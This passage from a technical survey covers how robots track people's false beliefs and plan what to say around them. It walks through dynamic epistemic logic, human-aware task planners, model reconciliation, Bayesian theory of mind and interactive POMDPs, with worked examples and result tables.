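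### What the guarantee covers

According to Dissing and Bolander, the robot will provably pass any false-belief task of any order, as long as its perception is correct and the story uses only supported actions. These are moving cubes into and out of boxes and people entering and leaving the room. The guarantee does not cover several standard tests in which one character tells another something untrue.

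The guarantee also requires that nobody discovers their own mistake. Dissing and Bolander leave recovery from false beliefs to future work, but the need for it can arise even when every action is supported. Suppose A believes that the cube is in box 1, comes back, and takes it out of box 2. The action is A: −In(red, box 2). In the world that A considers possible, the cube was never in box 2, so the action changes nothing there. In the model, A then still believes that the cube is in box 1 while she is holding it. If she puts it in box 3, the model has her believing that it is in both box 1 and box 3. If the action had the precondition that the cube is in box 2, the standard product update would have left her with no arrows at all. This rule has no preconditions, so she keeps her old belief alongside the new one.

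The system also doesn't support hearing a remark as an action. When the robot tells A where the cube is, her false belief stays in the model, so the robot could tell her again the next time she reaches for the box. Dissing and Bolander had added announcements by June 2020, when they presented the system in a talk, but belief revision was still future work.

### One belief store per person

Earlier robots kept a separate list of beliefs for each person. *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) describes how a robot called Leonardo did this. Leonardo ran one program to maintain its own beliefs and ran it again to model those of the person it was watching. Before adding each observation to the person's list, the robot converted it to that person's point of view and discarded anything outside a cone in front of the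 person or hidden behind an obstacle the robot had detected.

In one example, while a person is away, someone else swaps two snacks between boxes and shuts the lids. When she returns, she can see that the boxes are shut, so the robot updates that fact in its store of her beliefs. She cannot see the snacks, so her store still lists them in their old places. The robot can compare her store with its own to find what she is wrong about.

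*A framework for endowing an interactive robot with reasoning capabilities* (Milliez, Warnier and colleagues, 2014) presents SPARK, a component that works out facts such as "the book is on the table" from the geometry of a scene. The robot also keeps a store for each person, and Dissing and Bolander credit it with solving a first-order false-belief task.

Unlike Pepper, these robots can represent two people in the same room who see different things. But they fail on both the window story and the three-person story because the only false beliefs in those stories are about what someone else believes. Adding stores for nested beliefs would help, but three people need three stores at depth one, six more at depth two and another twelve at depth three. Pepper can answer questions of any depth from its final state, which has four worlds.

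Recent work has mostly focused on improving perception rather than on tracking more deeply nested beliefs. In *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue that logical belief tracking is brittle when sensors make errors. They combine four camera views to track cups that have no markers, some of which look alike. In one scene, two people each put a red cup in a room, and a third person carries the first cup to the room next door. The program has to identify which cup moved before it can determine whose belief is now false.

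*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a whole house with a single moving camera. The robot keeps one map of where it thinks each object is and another of where it thinks the person believes each object is. When it sees the person, it estimates the route she has taken since it last saw her and which objects were visible along the way. If she has passed an object in its new place, the robot replaces the old position in its map of her beliefs, so it needs no separate mechanism for correcting a false belief. It does not use what she fails to see. If she looks at the table where her mug used to be and it is gone, the robot's map of her beliefs still has the mug there.

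Kolb and colleagues tested this in a simulated house where someone had moved most of the objects while the person was out. The robot's estimate of where she believed an object was differed from her simulated belief by about 36 centimetres on average. Giving the program perfect object detection, poses and routes did not reduce the error, so most of it came from elsewhere, including the simulator. They also ran the system on a physical robot, a Stretch, but did not measure belief errors there. The Stretch could map objects, find a person and infer her beliefs, though with "substantial hardware limitations".

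Some other recent systems represent beliefs as probabilities, as in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025). Others use a model trained on images and text to describe beliefs in sentences. In an example from *MindPower* (2025), such a model processes a video and outputs that David thinks his mug is still on the table, although it is now in the dishwasher. *MindHelper* (2026) adds the rule that the robot should act only when a false belief is hindering the person, but demonstrates it with an avatar.

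### How tracking goes wrong

If Pepper misses a single event, it can mislead someone whose belief was correct. Suppose A leaves, B moves the red cube to box 2, and B then moves it back so quickly that the marker blurs and Pepper misses the second move.

| What happens | Where the cube is | Where the robot has it | Where the robot thinks A believes it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puts the cube in box 1 and leaves | Box 1 | Box 1 | Box 1 |
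| B moves it to box 2 | Box 2 | Box 2 | Box 1 |
| B quickly moves it back | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 1 |
| A returns and reaches for box 1 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 1 |

In the robot's state, the query ¬In(red, box 1) ∧ B_A In(red, box 1) is true: the red cube is not in box 1, but A believes it is. The robot therefore tells A that the cube is now in box 2. A was about to open the correct box, and if she trusts the robot, she now has a false belief. The robot cannot express doubt because the model treats it as always right. A standard false-belief question would not expose the error, because the robot would correctly answer that A believes the cube is in box 1.

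If A had been watching when the robot missed the move, the robot would have been wrong about both where the cube was and where she believed it was. The two locations would still have matched, so the robot would have said nothing until somebody asked.

Pepper's program treats everyone in view as seeing everything. If A has her back turned while B moves the cube, the program records that she knows, and the robot stays silent when she reaches for the wrong box. If B steps in front of A and the tracker loses her, the program treats A as having left the room, and the robot may later tell her about a move that she watched. *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2023) uses a similar shortcut on another Pepper, which counts the people in view to judge whether someone missed the swap. Kolb and colleagues estimate gaze direction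 from the hips and shoulders, because head direction is unreliable across a room, so their robot can miss what someone sees when she glances sideways without turning her body. They also treat walls as the only things that block the view.

Even a perfect estimate of gaze would not show what a person noticed. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (Belardinelli and Bolander, 2023) starts from an experiment in which people watch a video and count basketball passes. About half of them fail to notice a person in a gorilla costume walking through the middle of the players. Many are surprised to learn they missed it, because they assume they would have noticed.

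For each agent and each basic fact, Belardinelli and Bolander add another fact stating that the agent is paying attention to whether the basic fact is true. An agent learns only the parts of an event that she attends to. For the rest, she either keeps her old beliefs or adopts a default, such as "there is no gorilla", even if she was unsure before. She can also falsely believe that she is paying attention. These rules describe the gorilla experiment well, and they would let a robot represent someone who was in the room but absorbed in a phone call. They do not help the robot work out from its cameras what that person is attending to. Kolb and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that their simulated person perceives everything in view. They point out that nobody has collected data on what people in a realistic home or workplace are aware of.

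Forgetting is also hard to detect, since nothing visible happens when someone forgets. Yuan and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, assume that a belief lasts until something contradicts it, and Pepper's update rule has the same effect. A robot that assumes this will stay silent when h can't remember where she put her glasses, because she knew where they were when she put them down and the robot assumes she still does. The robots in *Artificial cognition for social human–robot interaction* (Lemaignan, Warnier and colleagues, 2017) can discard stored facts after a set time. Discarding a person's presumed beliefs in the same way would make the robot more likely to remind her, but someone would have to choose the time. If it is too short, the robot will tell her things she still remembers.

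Finally, people have beliefs from before the robot began watching. Pepper's test starts with all the cubes on the table and nobody in the room, and Kolb and colleagues initially give the robot and the person the same correct map. But suppose a colleague moved h's glasses from box 1 to box 2 while she was out, and someone switched the robot on afterwards. If its initial state is a single world with the glasses in box 2, the robot assumes she knows they are there and says nothing when she comes back and reaches for box 1, even though its sensors have worked perfectly. The modeller could include a world in which the glasses are still in box 1, so that the robot allows for her being wrong, but the robot would then have to ask her or watch where she looks to find out what she believes.

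## Planning what the robot does and says around people

After estimating what a person believes, a robot must decide what to do and whether to speak. It cannot give her orders, and she usually has more than one sensible next action, so the robot should be ready for any of them. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning*, point out that a robot can disturb a shared task by saying too much as well as by saying too little.

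### Plan, watch and plan again

Bolander and colleagues' glasses planner looks for an implicitly coordinated policy, in which each step makes sense to whoever has to take it. Its search graph has two kinds of node:

- An or-node is a situation in which somebody has to act. It counts as solved if the goal is true there, or if at least one available action leads to a solved node.
- An and-node is the result of an action, with every outcome that the planner cannot rule out in advance. It counts as solved only if all of those outcomes do.

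If r plans the glasses task using only its own actions, looking into box 1 leads to an and-node with two outcomes. An announcement reaches the goal from either outcome, so both outcomes and the look itself are solved. If r could not tell h about box 2, the look would remain unsolved, even though r could still succeed when the glasses were in box 1.

The planner then works backwards to choose a policy, counting the actions each node needs in the worst case. A goal node needs 0, an or-node needs one more than the lowest count among its actions, and an and-node needs the highest count among its outcomes. Looking and then telling therefore takes 2 actions. The planner returns a policy whose worst case is as short as possible.

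The robot follows the policy in a loop:

1. Update the epistemic state with every action that the cameras have detected, including r's own.
2. Stop designating any world that does not fit what r saw. If r finds the glasses in box 1, for example, the world with the glasses in box 2 is no longer designated.
3. If the goal is true, stop. Otherwise, if the policy has an action for r, do it.
4. If the policy leaves the next step to someone else, keep watching.
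5. If the policy does not cover the situation, make a new plan from here.

The last step lets the robot respond when a person does something unexpected. The loop handles only one action at a time, so people have to stand still while the robot acts. The robot's lights turn green when they may move.

Bolander and colleagues compared their planner with Engesser and colleagues' 2017 planner. In the main test, two to four agents had to pass each other in a corridor of 4 to 22 cells, each knowing only its own destination. The older planner was faster on small problems, but the new one overtook it as corridors got longer and agents were added. Bolander and colleagues report that the new planner was 19 times faster on the largest problem, presumably meaning the largest that both could solve, since the older planner failed to finish the three largest within 48 hours.

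The new planner did even better without bisimulation contraction, solving a problem with four agents and 16 cells about 43 times faster than the older planner. Every action in the corridor has only one event, so two states there are bisimilar only if they are identical, and contraction only adds computation. Contraction helps when agents don't see everything that happens. In a second test, two agents took turns flipping a coin, and only the one who flipped it saw the result. Contraction kept the state at two worlds, while without it the number of worlds doubled with each flip, which multiplies it by more than a million in 20 flips.

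The researchers also ran two tasks on a Pepper robot with a human partner. In the first, the robot and the human were each looking for their own cube. Four cubes were in four closed boxes, two within the robot's reach and two within the human's. The planner found a policy in which the robot looks into its two boxes and announces only the human's cube, if it finds it. In the second, the robot and the human had to pass each other on a floor grid marked with tape. Neither knew where the other was going, and they could not talk. The robot solved both tasks, but Bolander and colleagues do not report the number of runs, so there is no success rate. The planner cannot produce policies with loops, such as repeating a grasp until it works.

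### Preparing for the human's choices

Replanning lets a robot react to an unexpected choice, but only after the person has made it. Researchers at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory in Toulouse, build her possible choices into the plan from the start. Their work extends *HATP/EHDA* (Buisan, Favier and colleagues, 2022), a planner based on hierarchical task networks, which describe how to break tasks into smaller ones until only single actions are left. The planner gives r and h each their own network, beliefs and list of remaining tasks. On each of h's turns, the planner uses her tasks and beliefs to find the actions she might take next, and adds a branch for each. A solution must complete the task on every branch. The branches cover only the choices that the modeller wrote into h's network, so she can still act in ways the robot has not planned for.

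The original planner assumed that everyone immediately learns the effects of every action. Favier and colleagues replaced this assumption with rules about what people can observe. The modeller divides the environment into places, such as a kitchen and the room next door, and labels each fact as observable or inferrable. In their example, a robot puts sugar in a man's coffee and pushes the cup towards him while he is not paying attention. When he looks again, he can see that the cup is closer, because its position is observable. The sugar is inferrable, so he would know about it only if he had watched the robot add it or someone had told him.

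In this model, h's beliefs change when she acts, when she watches someone else act, when she sees the observable facts at her location, and when someone tells her something. The robot's beliefs are always correct.

### Deciding whether a difference matters

People can work together well while disagreeing about many things, so r should not correct every false belief. To find the ones that matter, the planner works out h's possible next actions twice, once from her beliefs and once from r's. The difference in beliefs is relevant if the two lists differ, or if an action on them would have different effects under the two sets of beliefs. Otherwise r stays silent.

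*Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023) uses the example of a person and a robot cooking pasta. While the person fetches the pasta from another room, the robot turns on the stove, salts the water and cleans the counter.

| Fact | Does h learn it when she returns? | Would not knowing it change her next action? | Does r tell her? |
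|---|---|---|---|
| The stove is on | Yes, she can see it | – | No |
| The water is salted | No | Yes, she might add salt again | Yes |
| The counter is clean | No | No, cleaning it is not part of her task | No |

If several facts differ, the planner looks for the smallest set that r has to mention. It tries each fact alone, then pairs, and so on, until the remaining differences no longer affect what h does next.

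The 2023 planner can also avoid the false belief by having r delay an action until h is there to see it. Here, r would turn on the stove while she is out and salt the water once she is back. The planner chooses this only if h does not have to wait.

Favier and colleagues tested both versions on computer-generated problems, without human participants. Each kind of task had 512 problems, and in 448 of those the robot and the human started with different beliefs. In the box task, the two fill boxes with balls and send the boxes off, and nobody can see afterwards how many balls a box contains. In the car task, the robot refills fluids while the human checks the lights.

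| Year and task | Solved by the original planner | Solved by the new planner | Plans in which r speaks | The same, with delays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, pasta | 18.6% | 100% | 54.9% | – |
| 2022, boxes | 25.0% | 100% | 68.8% | – |
| 2023, pasta | 18.6% | 100% | 69.5% | 65.2% |
| 2023, boxes | 25.0% | 100% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| 2023, car | 12.5% | 100% | 68.8% | 64.1% |

The success rates are weak evidence of how good the new planner is, because the original planner had no general way to handle different beliefs. That planner solved every problem in which r and h started with the same beliefs, 12.5% of the total, and in the car task it solved nothing else. In the 2022 tests, about four fifths of its failures came from an action that was impossible, such as picking up pasta that was no longer there. In the rest, everyone ended up waiting, for instance because h expected r to add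 salt that was already in the water.

In the 2023 tests, a robot that spoke whenever beliefs differed would have spoken in at least 87.5% of the problems. The new planner's robot spoke in 72.6% on average, or 68.1% with delays. It still had to speak in most problems, but the tests were designed to contain many disagreements, and a normal day in a kitchen would probably have fewer.

The test for relevance depends only on what h will do next, not on whether her mistake would harm the task in the end, so r may correct a harmless belief. The model also doesn't account for what people learn from not seeing something. If h believes that the pasta is in the kitchen, then goes there and sees none, her belief stays the same in the model, and r may tell her something she has just seen for herself.

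A more basic limitation is that the model allows h to have true or false beliefs, but not to be unsure. When she returns from the other room, the model assumes she believes the water is still unsalted. A real person who left a robot at work would expect it to have made some progress, and might wonder how much.

### The human leaves and comes back

Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, represent the human's beliefs as several possible worlds instead of a single set of beliefs. Their main example is about sorting cubes. A red cube is on the main table, next to the robot, and a white cube is on another table. The main table also has two boxes. Cubes from different tables must go into different boxes, but either box can be used for either table.

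While h goes to fetch the white cube, r has time for at most two actions. It picks up the red cube and puts it in box 1. She knows what r could have done, but not what it did, so she considers four worlds possible:

| World | Where the red cube is | Can h rule it out when she returns? |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | On the main table | Yes, she can see that it is not there |
| w₂ | In r's hand | Yes, she can see that r's hand is empty |
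| w₃ (actual) | In box 1 | No, unless the boxes are transparent |
| w₄ | In box 2 | No, unless the boxes are transparent |

With transparent boxes, only w₃ is left and r has no reason to speak. With opaque boxes, w₃ and w₄ both remain. She has to put the white cube she is holding in the empty box, but she does not know which box is empty. In the planner's model, she acts only if her action is possible in every world she considers possible, so she does not act. There are three ways to help her.

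The simplest option is for r to tell her that box 2 is empty. This rules out w₄, and she can put the white cube in box 2. It takes one sentence, but r may interrupt her just as she is about to ask.

If r waits, she can ask whether box 2 is empty and r can answer, which has the same effect. Waiting avoids unwanted remarks, but it works only if she realises that r knows the answer. In the model she does, since K_h(K_r(the red cube is in box 1) ∨ K_r(the red cube is in box 2)) is true. She might still do nothing, so the planner includes a branch for that case, where r speaks first.

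The third way is for r to do something informative in front of her. Suppose there is also a yellow cube on the main table, and it has to go in the same box as the red one. While h is away, r puts the red cube in box 1 and picks up the yellow one, but waits until she is back to put it in box 1 while she watches. If the red cube were in box 2, r would have put the yellow one there too, so she can rule out w₄ without either of them saying anything. The disadvantage is that r has to delay an action. With only two cubes, r could get a similar result by holding the red cube until she returns.

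A robot's action informs a person only if the person sees it. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025) presents a planner that uses people's field of view to adapt the robot's path so that they stay informed about what it is doing. This reduced participants' unnecessary movements without making the team worse at the task.

The planner by Favier and colleagues from 2023 would handle the return differently. It would assume that h still believed both boxes were empty and might put the white cube in box 1, so r would speak as soon as she came back. Allowing her to be unsure gives r more options, but makes planning much slower. Shekhar and colleagues report these results for sorting cubes into two boxes:

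| Cubes | Most actions r can take while h is away | Boxes | Most worlds in a state | Does r or h need to speak? | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Transparent | 4 | No | 9 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | Opaque | 4 | Yes | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 2 | Transparent | 7 | No | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 2 | Opaque | 7 | Yes | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | Transparent | 14 | No | 2 hours 46 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | Opaque | 14 | Yes | 3 hours 29 minutes |

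If r has m choices at each step and h is away for K steps, there can be up to mᴷ courses of action for her to consider. The planner runs before the task begins, so h does not have to wait for it, but needing more than three hours to plan for three cubes rules out most household errands. Shekhar and colleagues recommend the method for short face-to-face interactions. They also ran a cooking task, which took between 38 seconds and nine minutes. Their program is written in Python, and a faster implementation would shorten the planning time but would not remove the exponential growth. Gabriele Sartor and Alami presented another epistemic planner from this line of work at *HAXP* (2026), an ICAPS workshop on planning around people.

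### What a question or a remark costs

The Toulouse planners up to 2023 treat all messages as equally costly and instantaneous. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask* (2026) puts numbers on a related decision, whether a robot that has failed at something should try to fix the problem or first ask a person what went wrong. A correct repair costs 1, a question costs 3 because it interrupts someone, and a wrong repair costs 10 plus 1 for the correct repair that has to follow. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected cost of acting is

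p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p

People's answers are right 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time, and wrong 5% of the time. After a useless answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. The expected cost of asking is therefore

3 + 0.8 + 0.15(11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The two costs are equal when p is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because asking costs 5.4 and acting costs 7. One that is right 80% of the time should act, because acting costs 3 and asking costs 4.8. If a question costs only 1, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.82, and if it costs 10, it should never ask. No single rate of asking therefore suits every home or workplace, and a robot that asks at the right rate in a quiet kitchen would ask too often in an operating theatre.

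How useful a remark is also depends on who hears it. In *Theory of Mind and Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Bolander (2021) gives an example with two people, Lasse and Thomas. While Lasse is out, two cubes end up in the same box. If Thomas, who stayed in the room, says that he wants two cubes in the same box, the robot does nothing. If Lasse comes back and says the same, the robot replies, "It is already true."

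A robot that has more to say than people want to hear has to choose what to mention first. The method in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) picks the part of the plan that best distinguishes the robot's real intention from others the listener may think it has. This usually means starting near the end, with the steps that achieve the goal, since a listener can often work out the earlier steps from them. This is informative in theory, and a user study found that it was informative for people too.

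### Explaining by correcting the person's model

So far, r has spoken so that h can do her part, but it may also have to explain its own behaviour. Suppose r takes a longer route around the table to box 2 because the floor on the shorter route is wet. This looks like a mistake to h, who does not know about the floor. r needs to tell her that the floor is wet, because the steps of the plan alone would not explain the detour.

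Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues described this kind of explanation in 2017 and called it model reconciliation. The robot has its own model of the task and an estimate of the human's model. Its plan is optimal in its own model but not in hers, and an explanation is a set of changes to her model that makes the plan optimal there too. To find a small set, a program can search through versions of her model. *A unifying framework for expectation-aware AI planning*, from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, describes each state in this search as a whole planning problem, whereas a state in an ordinary planner is a situation. In the example, adding the wet floor to h's model is enough, and r can leave out everything else she does not know. Favier and colleagues' search for the fewest facts to mention works in much the same way, but it aims to correct what h does next rather than what she thinks of r's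 plan.

According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), studies with maps showed that people understood such explanations and considered them necessary. But the paper questions the focus on optimal plans, because finding one is undecidable in problems that mix separate steps with continuous quantities, such as a falling battery level, and because people often accept a plan that is merely reasonable.

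The standard method also assumes that the robot knows the human's model and that its own is correct, but either assumption can be wrong. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a dialogue in which either the robot or the human may be missing information, with a language model interpreting what they say.

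Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system of this kind for a wheelchair with a robot arm, which helps people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm with a joystick, and the robot offers to complete actions such as grasping a cup. If it does not offer an action that the user expects, she can ask why. A language model compares her question with the robot's lists of objects and actions to find out where the two models differ:

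| | Objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| In general | The robot does not know what a pineapple is | The robot has never learned to cut an apple |
| In this scene | The robot has not detected the purple mug | The robot cannot pour yet, because it believes it is not holding the bottle |

It may also find no difference, in which case the robot replies that the action is possible.

The user can then correct the robot. If it says that it cannot open the microwave because the door is already open, and she answers that the door is closed, the system updates the robot's model. If the robot has missed an object, a second program searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. She can correct only mistakes about the current scene this way, and cannot teach the robot a new skill. The system accepts her answer, so if she is wrong, the robot now has a false belief.

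Besch and colleagues wrote 40 short test conversations and ran each three times on a simulated copy of the robot:

| Task | Conversations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that an object is missing from the robot's model | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which precondition is not met | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggest how to recover a missing object | 16 | 78.1% |

Many of the errors with preconditions came from odd names in the robot's database. A kitchen cabinet was listed as "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised accuracy to 92.4%. A model given only the camera image, without the robot's beliefs, did considerably worse on all three tasks. This is to be expected, since refusals often result from mistaken beliefs, which a photograph cannot show.

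The test was small. One of the researchers graded the answers, and so did the language model that had produced them, though their grades agreed closely. On the real robot, the system answered every question correctly in two sequences, but the users were the researchers, who have not yet tested it with the people it is meant for.

This system infers what the user must have assumed from the question she asks, instead of tracking her beliefs. This is much easier than monitoring her with cameras, but the robot can correct a misunderstanding only after she notices that something is wrong.

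### Are first-order beliefs enough?

Favier and colleagues defend the simpler approach, in which r has one set of beliefs for itself and one for h. Their main argument is that it takes less modelling work. In dynamic epistemic logic, the description of walking into a kitchen might have to list every visible fact that the person learns. The Toulouse planner uses places and labels to work out what the person learns, so the modeller only has to describe how the action changes the world. With these first-order beliefs, it solved all 1,536 problems in the 2023 tests. A language with observability conditions, such as EPDDL, removes only part of this advantage, because the modeller still has to write conditions for each action.

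The best evidence that Bolander and colleagues' objection about nested beliefs matters for ordinary tasks is the work of Shekhar, Favier and Alami in Toulouse, who extended their own planner to beliefs of depth two a year later. In the cube example, r can wait for a question only if it expects h to ask, and she will ask only if she thinks r knows the answer. The trick with the yellow cube relies on the same belief. If h thought r had forgotten where the red cube was, seeing r put the yellow one in box 1 would tell her nothing. A first-order planner cannot check either condition, so its safest choice is to have r speak.

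Part of the 2024 planner's advantage, however, comes from representing uncertainty rather than from nesting beliefs. Allowing h to be unsure which box is empty takes several possible worlds but only beliefs of depth one, and these are enough for r to work out that it should tell her. Those worlds also account for much of the planning time. For a robot that can speak without causing much disruption, depth-one beliefs that allow for uncertainty would therefore probably be enough. Depth two becomes useful when speaking is disruptive and the robot has to judge whether staying silent or acting visibly would work instead.

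The corridor example is the strongest case for planning with more than two levels of perspective. In the corridor, r and h cannot talk, and r may have to step aside, expecting h to understand the situation well enough to move past and leave room for r's next move. Each change of turn adds another shift of perspective, so a long plan can exceed two levels. People who meet in a narrow hallway manage this without much thought, but they also use eye contact and gestures, which the planner does not allow.

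## Probabilistic models and language models as alternatives

People who meet in a hallway often guess where the other person is going from the way she starts to move, but the planners described so far make little use of such evidence. A standard epistemic state contains what a person considers possible, but not how likely she thinks each possibility is. The robot's model of her beliefs also changes only with what she could have seen or heard, so it stays the same if she walks to the wrong box. The references in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (2026) show that logicians have worked on probabilistic versions of dynamic epistemic logic since at least 2009, so this is a limit of the standard models and not of logic in general.

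### Working out a belief from what someone does

Suppose someone moved h's glasses from box 1 to box 2 while r was in another room. Since then, r has found them in box 2, but does not know whether h saw the move. Now h walks to box 1. In a logical model, she may still believe the glasses are in box 1 or believe they are in box 2. Bayesian theory of mind adds the assumption that people usually act sensibly given what they believe and want, which lets r infer h's belief from her action.

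The calculation needs some numbers, which are invented here:

- Before she moves, r gives equal probability to her believing that the glasses are in box 1 and that they are in box 2.
- There is an 80% chance that she wants her glasses, whatever she believes about where they are.
- If she wants them, she goes to the box where she believes they are 90% of the time.
- If she wants something else, she is equally likely to go to either box.

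Bayes' rule multiplies each case's initial probability (the prior) by the probability that she would walk to box 1 in that case (the likelihood). It then divides each product by the sum of the products, which is 0.50.

| Where she believes the glasses are | Does she want them? | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
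| Box 1 | No | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Box 2 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Box 2 | No | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The probability that she believes the glasses are in box 1 rises from 50% to 82%. Speaking helps only in the first case, where she wants the glasses and is wrong about where they are, and the probability of that case is now 72%. If the penalty is 1 for an unnecessary remark and 3 for a search in the wrong box, the expected penalty is 2.16 for staying silent and 0.28 for speaking, so r should speak.

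The answer depends on the assumptions. If the initial probability that she wanted her glasses were only 50%, the same walk would raise it to 70% instead of 82%.

An action can also change r's estimate of what she wants. Suppose r saw her put the glasses in box 1 and is 95% sure that she still believes they are there, but she walks to box 2. The probability that she believes they are in box 1 falls only from 95% to 81%, while the probability that she wants them falls from 80% to 53%. The most likely explanation is that she wants something else.

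In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) built this kind of reasoning on a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP describes an agent that cannot see everything, using the possible states, the actions and their likely effects, the observations the agent may receive, and the rewards it seeks. The agent's belief is a probability for each state, and a solution assigns an action to every belief. In a full model, the 90% in the example would come from solving h's POMDP for each thing she might believe and want. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) also inferred what the person had seen.

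### Detecting false beliefs

Before their work with Pepper, Hellou and colleagues used simulations to apply Bayesian theory of mind to an experiment that psychologists had run with 18-month-old children. One adult put a toy in one of two boxes, and a second adult moved it to the other. The first adult then tried to open the original box. If he had not seen the move, the children opened the box that now held the toy. If he had seen it, they helped him open the original box, apparently because they understood that he wanted it open for some reason other than getting the toy.

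A robot in the children's place has to infer both what the adult believes and whether he wants the toy. Hellou and colleagues generated 500 sequences of eight visits to the boxes for each test, and varied how often the simulated adult missed the move. When he had a false belief half the time, the model inferred one about half the time. The study doesn't report accuracy per visit, so the model could have got the overall rate right while being wrong about many individual visits. Inferring what he wanted was harder when he was not next to a box. When the test included every moment of the sequence, the model estimated that he wanted the toy less than 40% of the time, although he wanted it half the time.

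*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2023) gives better support because it tested a probabilistic model on real people. Teams of three searched for victims in a building in the video game Minecraft. Players marked rooms with symbols, but one player in each team had a different key to the symbols and could misread what was in a room. From what the players saw and did, the model detected the resulting false beliefs significantly better than chance and about as well as human observers. The model received a list of the objects in each player's view, which a robot would have to estimate from camera images.

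The likelihoods can also come from training instead of a hand-written model. In *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a robot learned to predict what a simulated human saw and believed, including which of two boxes he thought held a drill. LEAPT was more accurate than the comparison methods in most cases.

### Nesting one model inside another

So far r has only estimated what h believes about the glasses, but h may also have beliefs about r. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended the POMDP to cover this. In their interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, an agent has probabilities for the physical state together with a model of the other agent. For agents i and j, the interactive states at each level ℓ are:

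- IS_{i,0} = S, the set of physical states
- IS_{i,ℓ} = S × M_{j,ℓ−1} for ℓ ≥ 1, where M_{j,ℓ−1} is the set of models of j at the level below

Each model of j includes j's belief at that level and what j is trying to achieve. Agent i's belief at level ℓ is a probability distribution over IS_{i,ℓ}.

| Level | What r assigns probabilities to | Matching sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where the glasses are | B_r(box1) |
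| 1 | Also what h believes about where they are | B_r B_h(box1) |
| 2 | Also what h thinks r believes about where they are | B_r B_h B_r(box1) |

The level is therefore one less than the depth of the sentence. Unlike the sentences, the model can also represent r being 70% sure that h is 90% sure of something.

Representing beliefs in this detail takes a lot of computation. Suppose the glasses are in one of two boxes, everyone's goals are known, and r rounds each probability to a multiple of 10%. A belief about where the glasses are then has 11 possible values, so there are 2 × 11 = 22 interactive states at level 1. For r at level 2, h's belief is a distribution over those 22 states, and there are 44,352,165 ways to divide 100% among them in steps of 10%. Because the glasses could be in either box, r has almost 89 million interactive states to consider.

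Updating the probabilities is difficult too. To learn from h's action, r has to work out what h would have done under each model, which means solving her planning problem. Her problem contains a model of r, which contains a model of her, and so on down to level 0. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) explains that planning also depends on inference, because r has to simulate how its own actions would change h's beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi conclude that in general a program can compute only approximate solutions. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) proposed tracking a sample of the nested beliefs instead of all of them.

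*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces the running time much further, so that it grows only linearly with the nesting depth. But its nested part assumes that both agents can observe the whole environment. It can predict what the other agent intends to do, but it can't represent a mistaken belief about where the glasses are, so it would not help with the Sally-Anne story.

### A learner that models its teacher

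In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) tested a level-2 model with people. Each participant taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards differed in colour, fill, number and shape, and a rule might be that red cards go in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2 and green cards in either. The participant placed one card at a time, and the learner commented on what it thought the rule was. The session ended when the participant correctly declared that the learner knew the rule.

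The level-2 learner also estimated what the teacher thought the learner knew. It allowed for two biases in the teacher. She may keep placing typical examples, such as red and blue cards, and neglect the cards that would rule out other rules. She may also expect the learner's comments to be about the rule she has in mind. The learner kept several models of the teacher, with different degrees of bias, and gave more weight to those that predicted her choices. If it concluded that she had misjudged what it knew, it added a second sentence, such as "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", and told her that another rule was still possible.

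Callaghan and colleagues used the I-POMDP only to keep track of beliefs, and left out the planning, which is the most expensive part.

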